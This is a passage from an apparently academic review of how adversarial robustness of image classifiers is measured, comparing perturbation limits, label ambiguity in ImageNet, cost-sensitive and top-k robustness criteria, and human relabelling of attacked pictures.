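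| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.2% | 44.0% | 20.9% | 5.6% |
| Pixel-reweighted training | 46.7% | 38.0% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Salience mask drawn by people | 52.3% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Salience mask from a network | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

On unaltered pictures, every method that reduces the perturbations somewhere beats standard training. Friendly training, which uses no map, does slightly better than the human outlines at every budget, so the benefit may come mostly from training on weaker attacks rather than from protecting the right part of the picture. Training with randomly placed masks of the same area would show how much position matters.

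The results also vary with the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, salience-masked training raised a small network's accuracy from 28.4 to 35.1 per cent but lowered a larger network's from 45.5 to 36.5 per cent.

The bobsled picture shows why neither choice of region solves the label problem. Qin and colleagues saw faint shapes on the white background. Training with a mask over the bobsled would let an attack draw those shapes on the background and still teach the model to answer "bobsled". Pixel-reweighted training would weaken shapes on the background, but it would allow the full budget for changes to the bobsled itself, where an attack could remove the evidence for the original class. The maps are also unreliable. In one bird picture, the network's map included the hummingbird feeder, which helps predict the label but isn't part of the bird.

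### Training the model to follow the oracle

Addepalli and colleagues accept a large L-infinity budget and change the answer that the model should give within it. They divide the pictures in the ball into those that people would still give the original label and those that people would label differently. They then set three goals:

- The model should keep the original label wherever people would keep it, even if the change is visible.
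- It should adopt the new label wherever people would.
- If people can't assign a label, any answer is acceptable.

This is close to the error-region definition, but it exempts unrecognisable pictures. It also separates visibility from the label, which most early work on 16/255 did not do.

For CIFAR-10, they regard changes up to 8/255 as imperceptible, 16/255 as a mixture, and 32/255 as too large to be of practical interest because many pictures change class. In their 16/255 example, an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training would still train the model to label it "frog". The assumption that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible is doubtful, because attacks of that size on a different model have turned a house into a road in equally small pictures.

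People can't label millions of training images while a network trains, so Addepalli and colleagues use two kinds of attack in place of human labels. They raise the perturbation budget gradually, train in the usual way up to three quarters of the maximum, and then alternate between the two kinds of attack.

One kind follows the gradient of the partly trained model at a large budget. Because robust models have perceptually aligned gradients, these attacks tend to draw the wrong class, and the developers treat the model's own prediction as a stand-in for the human label. The training target is a blend:

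$$\alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat{\delta})$$

Here *f* gives the model's probabilities and δ̂ is the larger perturbation. Suppose the model gives "frog" a probability of 90 per cent and "deer" 5 per cent on the original picture, and 20 and 70 per cent on the picture perturbed by δ̂. If α is 0.8, the target becomes 76 per cent "frog" and 18 per cent "deer". The model can therefore give "deer" some probability instead of having to rule it out.

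The other kind of attack tries to fool the model while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original image small. The developers assume that people would still see the original class in the altered image, so the target is the model's answer for the original.

Their results for older methods show why they thought a new one was needed. The networks all classify CIFAR-10 images. PGD training is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES is a variant that penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and attacked images.

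| Training method and budget | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Random-search attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% | 18.9% |

Doubling the perturbation budget in PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 16 points but improved robustness at 16/255. With TRADES, the larger budget made the network worse at everything, including resisting attacks of the size it had trained on. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to conflicting labels. The TRADES result suggests that the training procedure can also fail, since a network that had only learned to ignore real differences should at least have become more stable at 16/255.

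They report that their method outperforms these and other defences on CIFAR-10 at both 8/255 and 16/255. They also report gains on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at 160 by 160 pixels. This is a useful step towards larger images, but Imagenette lacks the closely related classes that make the full dataset difficult.

Their measure of success at 16/255 is more open to question. They use random-search attacks, which don't use gradients, because these are less likely to make an image look like another object. In the table, PGD training at 8/255 keeps 26.5 per cent accuracy under the random search and 15.8 per cent under the gradient attack. Some of that gap may be frogs that the gradient attack made look like deer. But random search is usually a weaker attack, so the rest of the gap would be real errors it missed. Only human labels for the images in the gap could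 show how large each part is.

The training is circular in a similar way. If the model classifies an attacked frog as a deer because of features that wouldn't make a person see a deer, the blended target trains it to keep part of that mistake.

### Many kinds of change at once

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) test a model against several unrelated attacks instead of looking for one correct limit. They ask developers not to train on any of the attacks in their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, because a real defender can't know in advance what an attacker will do.

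The original version uses six attacks. One limits the L1 norm, which is the total size of all the changes. A second bends the picture slightly, and a third alters the frequencies that a JPEG file stores. The remaining three add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, and choose the pattern's details to mislead the model. Many of the changes are plainly visible. Kang and colleagues require only that an attack not change the label people would give the image.

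Attacks this different have no common unit of size, so the benchmark compares each result with what a specialised defence can achieve. For an attack *A* and a model *M*,

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths of the attack. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracies that a ResNet-50 reached at the same strengths after training against that attack. If the model's accuracies total 240 points and the reference accuracies total 400, the score is 60. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

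Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them with targeted attacks. These are some of the results, with an ordinary network for comparison.

| Training | Unaltered | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
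| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, norm 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but reduced the average for the other attacks by almost 5 points. A developer who looked only at the L-infinity score would choose 16/255 and get a network that is less robust to fog, snow and distortion. This is an argument against training at 16/255 even if the perturbations are imperceptible and don't change the label.

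The benchmark's main weakness is again that an image's label may no longer be correct after an attack. The benchmark sets one maximum strength for each attack, at the point where a specially trained network falls below 25 per cent accuracy or where the images begin to confuse people. Because this limit applies to the whole attack, it doesn't exclude individual images whose class has changed. An average over attacks can also hide a complete failure against one of them, which would matter a great deal if an opponent had found that attack.

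Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, later rebuilt ImageNet-UA around eighteen new attacks. A wider selection is harder to prepare for, but scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though both are called ImageNet-UA.

### How the proposals compare

A replacement for the 16/255 limit should exclude perturbations that contain object parts like those Qin and colleagues saw, but allow visible changes that a good classifier should withstand. Other groups must also be able to reproduce the scores measured under it.

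| Proposal | Excludes added object parts? | Admits harmful visible changes? | Can other groups reproduce the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distance | Only with a small limit | Some, such as mild recolouring | Yes, with the same measuring network and attack code |
| Projected displacement | Unproven for faint parts | Noise and blur, but often not fog or brightness | Yes, with the same reference pictures |
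| Varying budgets | No | Only within the usual norm | Yes, because the test is unchanged |
| Oracle-aligned training | Partly, by the choice of attack | Yes, up to 16/255 | Yes, with standard attacks |
| Many attacks | No | Yes, many kinds | Yes, with the same version |

No proposal clearly passes the first test, and none of these studies asked people to label the attacked pictures. The perceptual distance comes closest to having human support, but its experiment measured whether people noticed a change. A limit strict enough to hide every change would also exclude the fog and snow that a self-driving car must handle. The collection of attacks covers such conditions best, but it does not settle the dispute over added objects.

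Every score can be reproduced, but some rules require much more than a single number. Kang and colleagues released their attack code, calibrated strengths, reference accuracies and trained networks in the repository *advex uar*. A new group needs most of these to compute a comparable score. For projected displacement, a group needs the same 50 pictures per class, and the procedure that selects them starts from a randomly chosen picture.

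An L-infinity limit requires none of this. It is the same constraint for every image and network, and an attacker can enforce it exactly by clipping each value. Researchers have spent years strengthening attacks for it, and new results can be compared directly with older ones at the same limit. The proposals still depend on it. Redgrave and Czajka test with AutoAttack under L-infinity limits, and Muthukumar and colleagues add their rule to an L-infinity limit. Addepalli and colleagues kept the norm because they think building a distance measure that matches human perception is as hard as building a network that matches human answers.

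The move to 4/255 has also made replacing the distance measure less urgent. A smaller limit leaves less room for an attack to draw another object, such as a washer, into the image, so benchmark organisers can avoid much of the label problem without agreeing on a new distance. However, their benchmarks then don't test larger changes, including visible ones that would not confuse a person.

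## Proposals that change which errors count

Under robust accuracy, only one of the 1,000 classes counts as correct, and the other 999 are equally wrong. Changing the perturbation limit does not change this rule. Other researchers have questioned the rule because many ImageNet pictures have more than one defensible answer and some wrong answers are much worse than others.

### Pictures with several correct labels

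ImageNet's builders searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether each picture contained it. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that people can truthfully answer yes when the class is only one of several things in the picture. One picture labelled "monitor" also shows a desk, a lamp, a mouse and a keyboard, all of which are ImageNet classes. Some other classes are different names for the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". About 29 per cent of the pictures that Beyer and colleagues re-annotated contained several objects or an object with synonymous labels.

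In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Their counts give the following shares, with synonyms treated as one class.

| What the new labels show | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| One valid label, the same as the original | 57% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 31% |
| At least one valid label, but not the original | 8% |
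| No object from any ImageNet class | 4% |

The share of images with several correct labels depends on how thoroughly annotators look for objects. Earlier relabelling efforts put it between 11 and 22 per cent, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to asking annotators to find every object first. By any of these estimates, thousands of images have more than one correct label.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation images that are pixel-for-pixel identical to training images but have different labels. A model can therefore be marked wrong on an unperturbed image for predicting the label it was trained on.

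An attacker can exploit this ambiguity. Suppose that, for a picture of a portable computer, a model assigns a probability of 48 per cent to "laptop", the original label, and 46 per cent to "notebook". Its answer is correct, but an attack that moves two percentage points from "laptop" to "notebook" produces an error. Now suppose the model assigns 95 per cent to "golden retriever" for a picture of one, and an attack makes it assign 90 per cent to "garbage truck". A model that failed on only one of these two pictures would score 50 per cent, whichever picture it was.

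Adversarial attacks often make a model confuse related classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, attacked seven ordinary networks and tested each attacked picture on the others. In 71 per cent of the successful cases, the new class was already among the model's five most likely classes for the original picture. About 85 per cent of attacked pictures of dogs and their relatives were assigned to another class in the same group, which contains 130 of the 1,000 classes. One of the two attacks allowed perturbations of up to 38/255, so even large perturbations often led only to a related class.

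However, these attackers did not have full access to the network they fooled, so the results show which errors happen easily, not which ones an attacker with full access could force. Robust networks may also resist distant errors better. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that when a robust CIFAR-10 network was attacked at 8/255, the success rate for getting vehicles classified as animals could fall almost to zero.

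### Accepting any valid label

The simplest remedy is to count an answer as correct if it matches any label that people accept for the picture. Beyer and colleagues introduced this score as ReaL ("reassessed labels") accuracy. Volkov and colleagues also accept synonyms, so "notebook" is correct wherever "laptop" is. On unaltered pictures, the change raised the accuracy of the conventionally trained classifiers they tested by at most 1.2 percentage points.

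The effect under attack could be much larger, because an attacker looks for pictures where the model scores two labels almost equally. But under any relaxed rule, rescoring the pictures from an old attack would overestimate robustness. That attack may have produced "notebook" because it was the easiest error to cause. If "notebook" no longer counts as an error, the attacker has to try again with a loss that rewards only answers outside the accepted set.

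A list of valid labels also describes the picture before the attack. We can use it to accept "notebook" as a label for a laptop, but not to check whether the attack has added a washer beside a bobsled.

### Keeping a set of answers stable

Researchers often report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) looked for a similar rule for robustness. Let $F^k(x)$ be the set of the model's $k$ highest-scoring classes for image $x$. Leino and Fredrikson show that requiring this set to stay the same throughout the perturbation ball can be stricter than the ordinary robustness rule.

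Suppose a perturbation can change the gap between any two scores by at most 1. For a dog, the model's top scores are 9.0 for "golden retriever", 5.0 for "Labrador retriever" and 4.8 for "tennis ball". No attack can change the top answer, yet an attack can swap the next two classes and so alter the top-2 set. For a portable computer, the scores are 9.0 for "laptop", 8.8 for "notebook" and 4.0 for "desk". Here the top answer is unstable but the top-2 set is safe. Leino and Fredrikson therefore accept a picture if the set is stable for at least one size up to a chosen limit *K*:

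$$\exists\, k \le K:\quad F^k(x') = F^k(x)\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

With *K* = 2, both pictures pass. A stricter version, affinity robustness, also requires the stable set to lie within a group the developer approved in advance. The developer could approve "laptop" with "notebook" but not "golden retriever" with "garbage truck".

They built networks that try to prove the property for each picture and reject the picture if the proof fails. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures whose true label is in a set that the network has proved stable.

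| Dataset | What must stay stable | Certified accuracy | Pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | One answer | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | A set of up to 3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | One answer | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | A set of up to 5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | A set within one of 20 broad groups | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One answer | 22.4% | 63.9% |
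| Tiny-ImageNet | A set of up to 5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge that some of this gain comes from an easier rule. That rule makes sense for the satellite pictures, many of which show a highway running through a field or past houses, because the dataset allows only one label per picture. The network limited to a single label rejected 39 per cent of the highway pictures, and the network allowed sets of up to three labels certified 72 per cent of the rejected pictures.

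Without approved groups, the rule does not account for how bad an error is. A stable pair of "golden retriever" and "garbage truck" passes. An attacker may still be able to choose which of the two comes first, so the guarantee gives little protection to a system that acts only on its top answer. On CIFAR-100, 22 per cent of the images certified with sets of up to five classes had a set that included classes from more than one of the dataset's broad groups.

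The experiments also used a much smaller budget than the disputed 16/255. Their L2 budget of 0.141, if spread evenly over a 64 by 64 picture, changes each value by about a third of 1/255. An ImageNet benchmark could more simply test whether the true label stays among the top five predictions under attack. Leino and Fredrikson object that nobody knows the true label when a system is in use, but this matters less for a benchmark, which has labels.

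### Weighing errors by cost

Approved groups divide errors into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, allow finer distinctions with a cost matrix *C*. The entry $C_{yj}$ is the harm done if an attacker turns a picture of class *y* into one that the model assigns to class *j*. They define the robust cost as

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j} C_{y_i j}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{class } j \text{ is not provably out of reach for picture } i\big]$$

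where *N* is the number of pictures for which at least one error has a cost. If "notebook" costs 0 for a laptop and "garbage truck" costs 10 for a dog, a model that could make both errors has a robust cost of 10. The laptop doesn't enter the average if none of its possible errors has a cost.

The formula adds up the costs of every class the attacker might reach, although the attacker needs only one. With 1,000 classes, 400 trivial errors with a cost of 0.05 each would outweigh one serious error with a cost of 10. The highest cost among the reachable errors would better measure what a single attack can do.

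Zhang and Evans tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and conceded that neither has an obvious set of costs. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger pictures, including full ImageNet with a small network. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer. If $p_A$ is the probability of that answer, $p_B$ the highest probability of any costly class, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

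$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big]$$

can produce a costly error. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels the noisy copies "laptop" 60 per cent of the time and "notebook" 35 per cent. If every error counts, $p_B$ is 0.35 and the safe distance is 0.16. If confusing the two is harmless and the most likely harmful class has a probability of 1 per cent, the safe distance is 0.64. The classifier is the same, but the safe distance is four times as large because the guarantee no longer covers confusing a laptop with a notebook.

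Xin and colleagues also trained networks with such costs. On Imagenette, they counted only certain wrong answers for one class as errors. The share of that class's pictures with a guarantee at an L2 norm of 0.5 rose from 79.2 per cent with the best standard method to 86.3 per cent, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, they made calling a malignant growth benign ten times as costly as the reverse, and the corresponding share rose from 21.1 to 34.4 per cent. Costs have a clear meaning in that medical task, but a norm of 0.5 is about a fiftieth of the largest L2 norm possible at 16/255 on a cropped ImageNet picture.

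#### Costs from a class tree

ImageNet has about a million pairs of true and predicted classes, too many to rate by hand, so some researchers derive the severity of each error from a tree of classes. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) measures how far up the tree the smallest group containing both the true class and the predicted class is. Confusing two breeds of retriever is therefore less severe than confusing a dog with a truck, because the retrievers share a group much lower in the tree. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a simpler rule for CIFAR images, counting only errors that cross from one broad group to another.

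Jeanneret and colleagues used photographs of 1,010 species arranged in an eight-level evolutionary tree. A network trained at 4/255 classified 31.4 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 12.3 per cent under a 50-step attack. Its wrong answers were on average 3.21 levels from the correct species before the attack and 3.20 under it. The attack caused more errors but not more distant ones, as expected from a loss that counts all errors equally. Jeanneret and colleagues also designed attacks that target only classes beyond a chosen distance, which are needed to test severe errors fairly. Training a network on the broad groups before the species helped slightly, raising accuracy under the ordinary attack to 13.4 per cent and lowering the average distance to 3.06.

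Distance in a class tree is a rough guide to how severe an error is. Vasudevan and colleagues found that "goblet" and "vase" are four levels apart in WordNet, the dictionary that supplied ImageNet's classes, although people easily confuse them. Their panel of five reviewers judged each error directly, and called it major if a person who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong. Of the 676 apparent errors that one large model made on unaltered pictures, 298 were correct or unclear, or had a faulty original label. About 41 per cent of the remaining 378 were major. Direct judgement measures severity better than distance in a tree, but each judgement applies to one picture and one wrong answer, so each new attack would need new judgements.

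Penalizing distant errors more heavily can also make the label problem worse. "Washer" is a distant error for a bobsled, so if an attack really had turned the bobsled into a washer, the model would receive the highest penalty for a correct answer. Every rule so far uses the original picture's labels as its reference, and only someone who looks at the attacked picture can correct that.

### Asking people to label the attacked picture

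In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and marked each label as high or low confidence.

The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score becomes 7,371 correct out of 9,273, or 79.49 per cent.

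In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive. The others were ambiguous, with no clear object. About 280 pictures, or 11 per cent of the network's errors, therefore seem to have changed class. Including the ambiguous pictures raises the share to 28 per cent.

Even the larger share is only about half of the 53 per cent needed to raise the feature-denoising score on ImageNet at 16/255 to its level at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show that relabelling can change a benchmark score by several points without explaining most of the failures. They can't show what the share would be on ImageNet at 16/255, where the images are much larger and the budget is twice as large.

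The rescored figure is also biased in the network's favour, because nobody relabelled the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got "right", and any invariance errors among them still count as successes. The team assumed that people would label all of these pictures correctly when it estimated human accuracy at 90.46 per cent.

Some of the pictures were also hard to label before the attack. The human judges averaged about 64 per cent on the attacked pictures, 25 per cent lower than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. There were only three judges, all from the research team, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Bartoldson and colleagues published some of the pictures as an online quiz so that others could check them.

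### What relabelling would take on ImageNet

People judging ImageNet images would have to choose among 1,000 classes, many closely related, instead of CIFAR-10's ten familiar ones. Beyer and colleagues made the task manageable by using several models to suggest labels and showing people at most eight at a time. They still needed 37,988 labelling tasks, each done by five people, to cover 24,889 images. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and had to revise the instructions repeatedly as new problems came up.

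Attacked pictures bring two further difficulties. The perturbation may also fool the models that suggest labels, so the list should combine suggestions for the original picture with the attacked network's answer and leave room for other labels. Judges also can't settle difficult cases by researching where a picture came from. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species of one snake by tracing the photograph to the biologist who took it, but for an attacked picture, such a search would recover the original label rather than establish what the altered picture now shows. Judges would have to rely on sight, and many couldn't tell two similar snakes apart even without a perturbation.

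It would help to start with the 28,685 images for which Volkov and colleagues found a single valid label that matches the original. A disagreement after the attack would then be less likely to come from an existing labelling error.

Estimating how often the label changes would not take much work. A random sample of 400 errors from one network would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The controls would be 400 of the network's successes, 400 unaltered pictures and 400 pictures with random noise. If five people judged each picture, the study would need 8,000 judgements, fewer than the roughly 14,000 collected for the LPIPS-based defence.

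Correcting every score on a public ranking would take far more work. A network such as ConvNeXt-L, with about 77 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 25 per cent at 16/255, would make roughly 26,000 new errors on the validation set. That is about as many pictures as Beyer and colleagues relabelled, and the work would have to be repeated for each network because the attack depends on the network. Relabelling a sample of the errors for each network is more realistic.

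### Agreement with people as the goal

Another approach is to drop the original label and directly measure how well a model predicts what people see. Reznik and colleagues did this in the study mentioned earlier, using pictures designed to make robust networks give different answers.

They generated pictures with BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. For each picture, they assigned a different class to each of two networks. A search program tried many lists of numbers, repeatedly adjusting them towards the more successful ones, looking for a picture that both networks would place in their assigned classes with high confidence. Four networks gave six pairs, and eight classes gave 56 ordered pairs. They made three pictures for each combination, 1,008 in total, and ten people judged each one.

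On pictures designed to fool it, each network predicted individual choices no better than chance (48.6 to 51.3 per cent), while the majority vote of the other people predicted them far better. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time.

The design fixes the networks' average at 50 per cent, but an individual network could have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers from one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent. None of the four networks came close to this in the actual experiment.

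All four networks were trained at 4/255, and the result doesn't contradict their robust accuracy at that budget. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to real photographs. The generated pictures are not perturbed photographs, so they have no perturbation budget. They test what the network has learned about pictures farther from real photographs, where training at 4/255 gives no direct guidance.

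Among the 17 other robust networks in the study, Reznik and colleagues also found no significant correlation between accuracy under attack at 4/255 and agreement with people. These networks, all from the top of one ranking, are too few and too similar to rule out a link, and the study included no ordinary networks for comparison. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust training may therefore bring a network closer to human judgement at first, but further gains in robustness may not bring it any closer.

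Measuring a model by its agreement with people has an advantage over using a fixed label, because how much people agree with one another sets a fair upper limit. If half the judges see a laptop and half a notebook, no model can be expected to predict every answer. But agreement with people isn't the right goal for every classifier. A program that examines skin lesions should match the biopsy, even where most people would guess otherwise.

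Researchers could also apply the method to the disputed budget. They would search within 16/255 of a real photograph, instead of in a generator's output, for pictures on which two robust networks disagree, and then ask people what they see. If one network kept the label "bobsled" and the other switched to "washer", the one whose label differed from what people saw would lose credit.
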